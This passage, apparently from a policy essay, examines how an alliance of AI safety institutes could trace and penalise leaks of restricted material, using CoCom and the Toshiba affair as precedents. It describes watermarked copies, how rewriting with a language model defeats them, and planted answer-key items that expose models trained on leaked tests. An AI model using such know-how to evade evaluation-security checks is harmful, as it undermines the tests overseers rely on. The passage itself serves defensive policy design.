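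Marked copies, in which the wording differs slightly for each partner, can show whose copy leaked. Suppose the UK sends a hacking protocol to nine partners and chooses 12 places where either of two wordings would do. That gives 4,096 possible versions, so each partner's copy can differ from every other in several places. If the whole document appears online, the UK can identify whose copy it was. If only a page with three of those places appears, that page has just eight possible versions, so at least two partners must have received the same one.

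A thief can also remove the marks by rewriting the text, which a language model can do in moments. A mark shows which partner's copy leaked but not who leaked it, since an intruder may have stolen it from the partner. London should mark the instructions but not the test questions, because rewording a question can change a model's score.

**Planted test items** can reveal that somebody trained a model on a leaked test. London could add 20 four-option multiple-choice questions about invented facts to a test of 1,000 questions. Each partner's answer key would mark different, randomly chosen answers to these questions as correct. A model that had never seen the test would match any one key on about five of the 20, and would match 15 or more by luck about once in 260,000 tries. With nine keys to compare, the chance of a false match is about one in 29,000. If a model picked Seoul's answers 18 times,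 London could be fairly sure that Seoul's copy had leaked. The planted questions would change an ordinary score by at most two percentage points.

This works only if London can query the model and the thief trained it on the answers. It would not reveal a criminal who used the protocol by hand. For incident records, the sender could plant a false password that raises an alarm when somebody tries it.

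Rivals can also help detect breaches. West German officials told American researchers in the 1970s that West German companies often watched for foreign competitors evading CoCom's rules. An AI developer would have the same motive to report a competitor that seemed to have trained on a secret test. The alliance should check such reports carefully, because the developer would also gain from a false one.

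None of these methods would catch a government that interprets the rules too loosely. To find one, the institutes could send every member the same ten sample items each year and compare the rulings. If nine members require a licence to share a technique and the tenth doesn't, they can discuss the difference before anything leaks.

### From suspicion to proof

Alarms are often wrong when real leaks are rare. Suppose 200 people across the alliance can read restricted files and one of them is leaking. If a monitoring system flags 80% of leakers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about two innocent people on average, and the chance that a flagged person is the leaker is only about 29%. An alarm therefore justifies checking the records but not suspending an institute.

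The CIA faced a harder version of this problem in August 1987, when it told American officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself, as well as its subsidiary, had transferred microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. A Pentagon official wanted the agency to publish only what it could prove in court, while members of Congress used the evidence to attack Japan. The author complains that officials often failed to distinguish an intelligence case from a legal one.

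An alliance could agree on a different standard of evidence for each response. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to make an institute preserve its logs and stop new deliveries of the affected material for 30 days. To suspend the institute for longer, the members would need findings from an investigator who had seen both sides' evidence. Prosecutors would have to meet the usual criminal standard.

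### Penalties that members would use

Long before the Toshiba case, a 1951 law allowed the United States to cut off aid to any country, including an ally, that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. It never did so, partly because the president could certify that ending the aid would harm American security. The State Department published the country, product and value in each such case, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* suggests that this publicity may have deterred some sales.

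Smaller penalties are more credible because members might actually impose them. A convenient one for the AI institutes is withholding access to new material, which is most valuable to the institutes that use it. The scheme below is an example.

| Finding | Response | What the member still receives |
|---|---|---|
| An institute loses material by accident and reports it within three days | Repairs and a new inspection | Everything outside the affected category |
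| A firm deceives its government | The government investigates, and all members stop supplying the firm | Everything, if the government cooperates |
| A government interprets an entry too loosely | Members agree on a common reading, and withhold similar items until they do | Everything else |
| A government announces an exception in advance | Other members may withhold related material | Everything else |
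| Material leaks through a contractor or a third country | All members stop using that route until an inspector approves it | The same material by a safer route |
| A government hides a leak, or passes on material in secret | A year without the most sensitive material, then a new inspection | Public material, ordinary tests and urgent warnings |

Leniency toward members that promptly report their own leaks matters most, because leaks are so hard to detect that the alliance will depend on members to admit them. Microsoft expelled the partner it held responsible for a leak in 2012, but a member such as Japan would be harder for an alliance to replace than a security company was for Microsoft.

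Tiered membership would limit in advance the damage a breach could do. Institutes in the top tier could hold copies of the strongest techniques, while those in the next tier could only use them on the owner's server. Members should assign tiers based on inspections of each institute's security, and any institute that met the published standard should be able to move up. Otherwise, an institute's tier would depend on whether Washington favored its government.

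The standard could require a list of named readers, an isolated computer, logs kept for two years, and the same checks on contractors as on staff. Inspectors from two other members would visit each member every year, including the United States. The United States and Japan set a precedent after the Toshiba case, when they agreed to exchange teams of export-control experts. Kenya's institute might need money to meet the standard, and paying for a secure room would probably cost the other members less than a leak.

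### The cost of punishing an ally

The usual argument against penalties is that a resentful ally may leave or share less. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions before 1987 because it feared that pressure might end CoCom. When Congress later agreed on sanctions against Toshiba, Japan called the plan "deplorable" because its own courts and ministries had already punished the company. The European Community also protested.

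Bown adds that harsh penalties can make allies less willing to agree to controls. The American trade law of August 1988 allowed future sanctions on foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules, and lawsuits to recover the cost of restoring American military readiness. But CoCom's members had to agree before anything went on the control list, and the more an entry might cost an ally's companies, the less willing that ally would be to accept it. An AI institute that feared harsh penalties might likewise argue that its techniques were too weak to need control, and it might also stop looking for leaks.

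Suspending a member's access to safety material can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the breach. If Japan's institute lost access to a test for dangerous behaviour, Japanese hospitals might install a model that would have failed it.

The Toshiba case is also the best evidence that pressure can work. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations to five years, and MITI promised to double its screening staff. By January 1988, 2,187 Japanese companies had begun teaching employees the stricter rules. The National Academies later reported that, nearly three years after the incident, Japan still appeared committed to far more rigorous controls than before. The change also influenced Europe, where officials had argued against controls by saying that Japan would sell the goods anyway.

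However, Japan made most of these reforms before the American sanctions became law, so publicity and the threat of sanctions probably did more than the sanctions themselves. Congress had weakened the sanctions by then, and they were partly symbolic, since the American military still needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The Soviet Union collapsed before it became clear whether the tougher penalties for future breaches would strengthen CoCom or divide it.

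An alliance can keep most of the benefit of pressure by setting the accused government a deadline to investigate and telling it in advance how to avoid suspension. If Japan had received such an offer in 1986, it might still have denied everything, but an investigator from a third country would not have had to rely on Toshiba's account. Members should also keep sending a suspended ally urgent warnings about dangerous models, with the attack methods removed, because withholding the warnings would endanger the public without making the leaked material safer.
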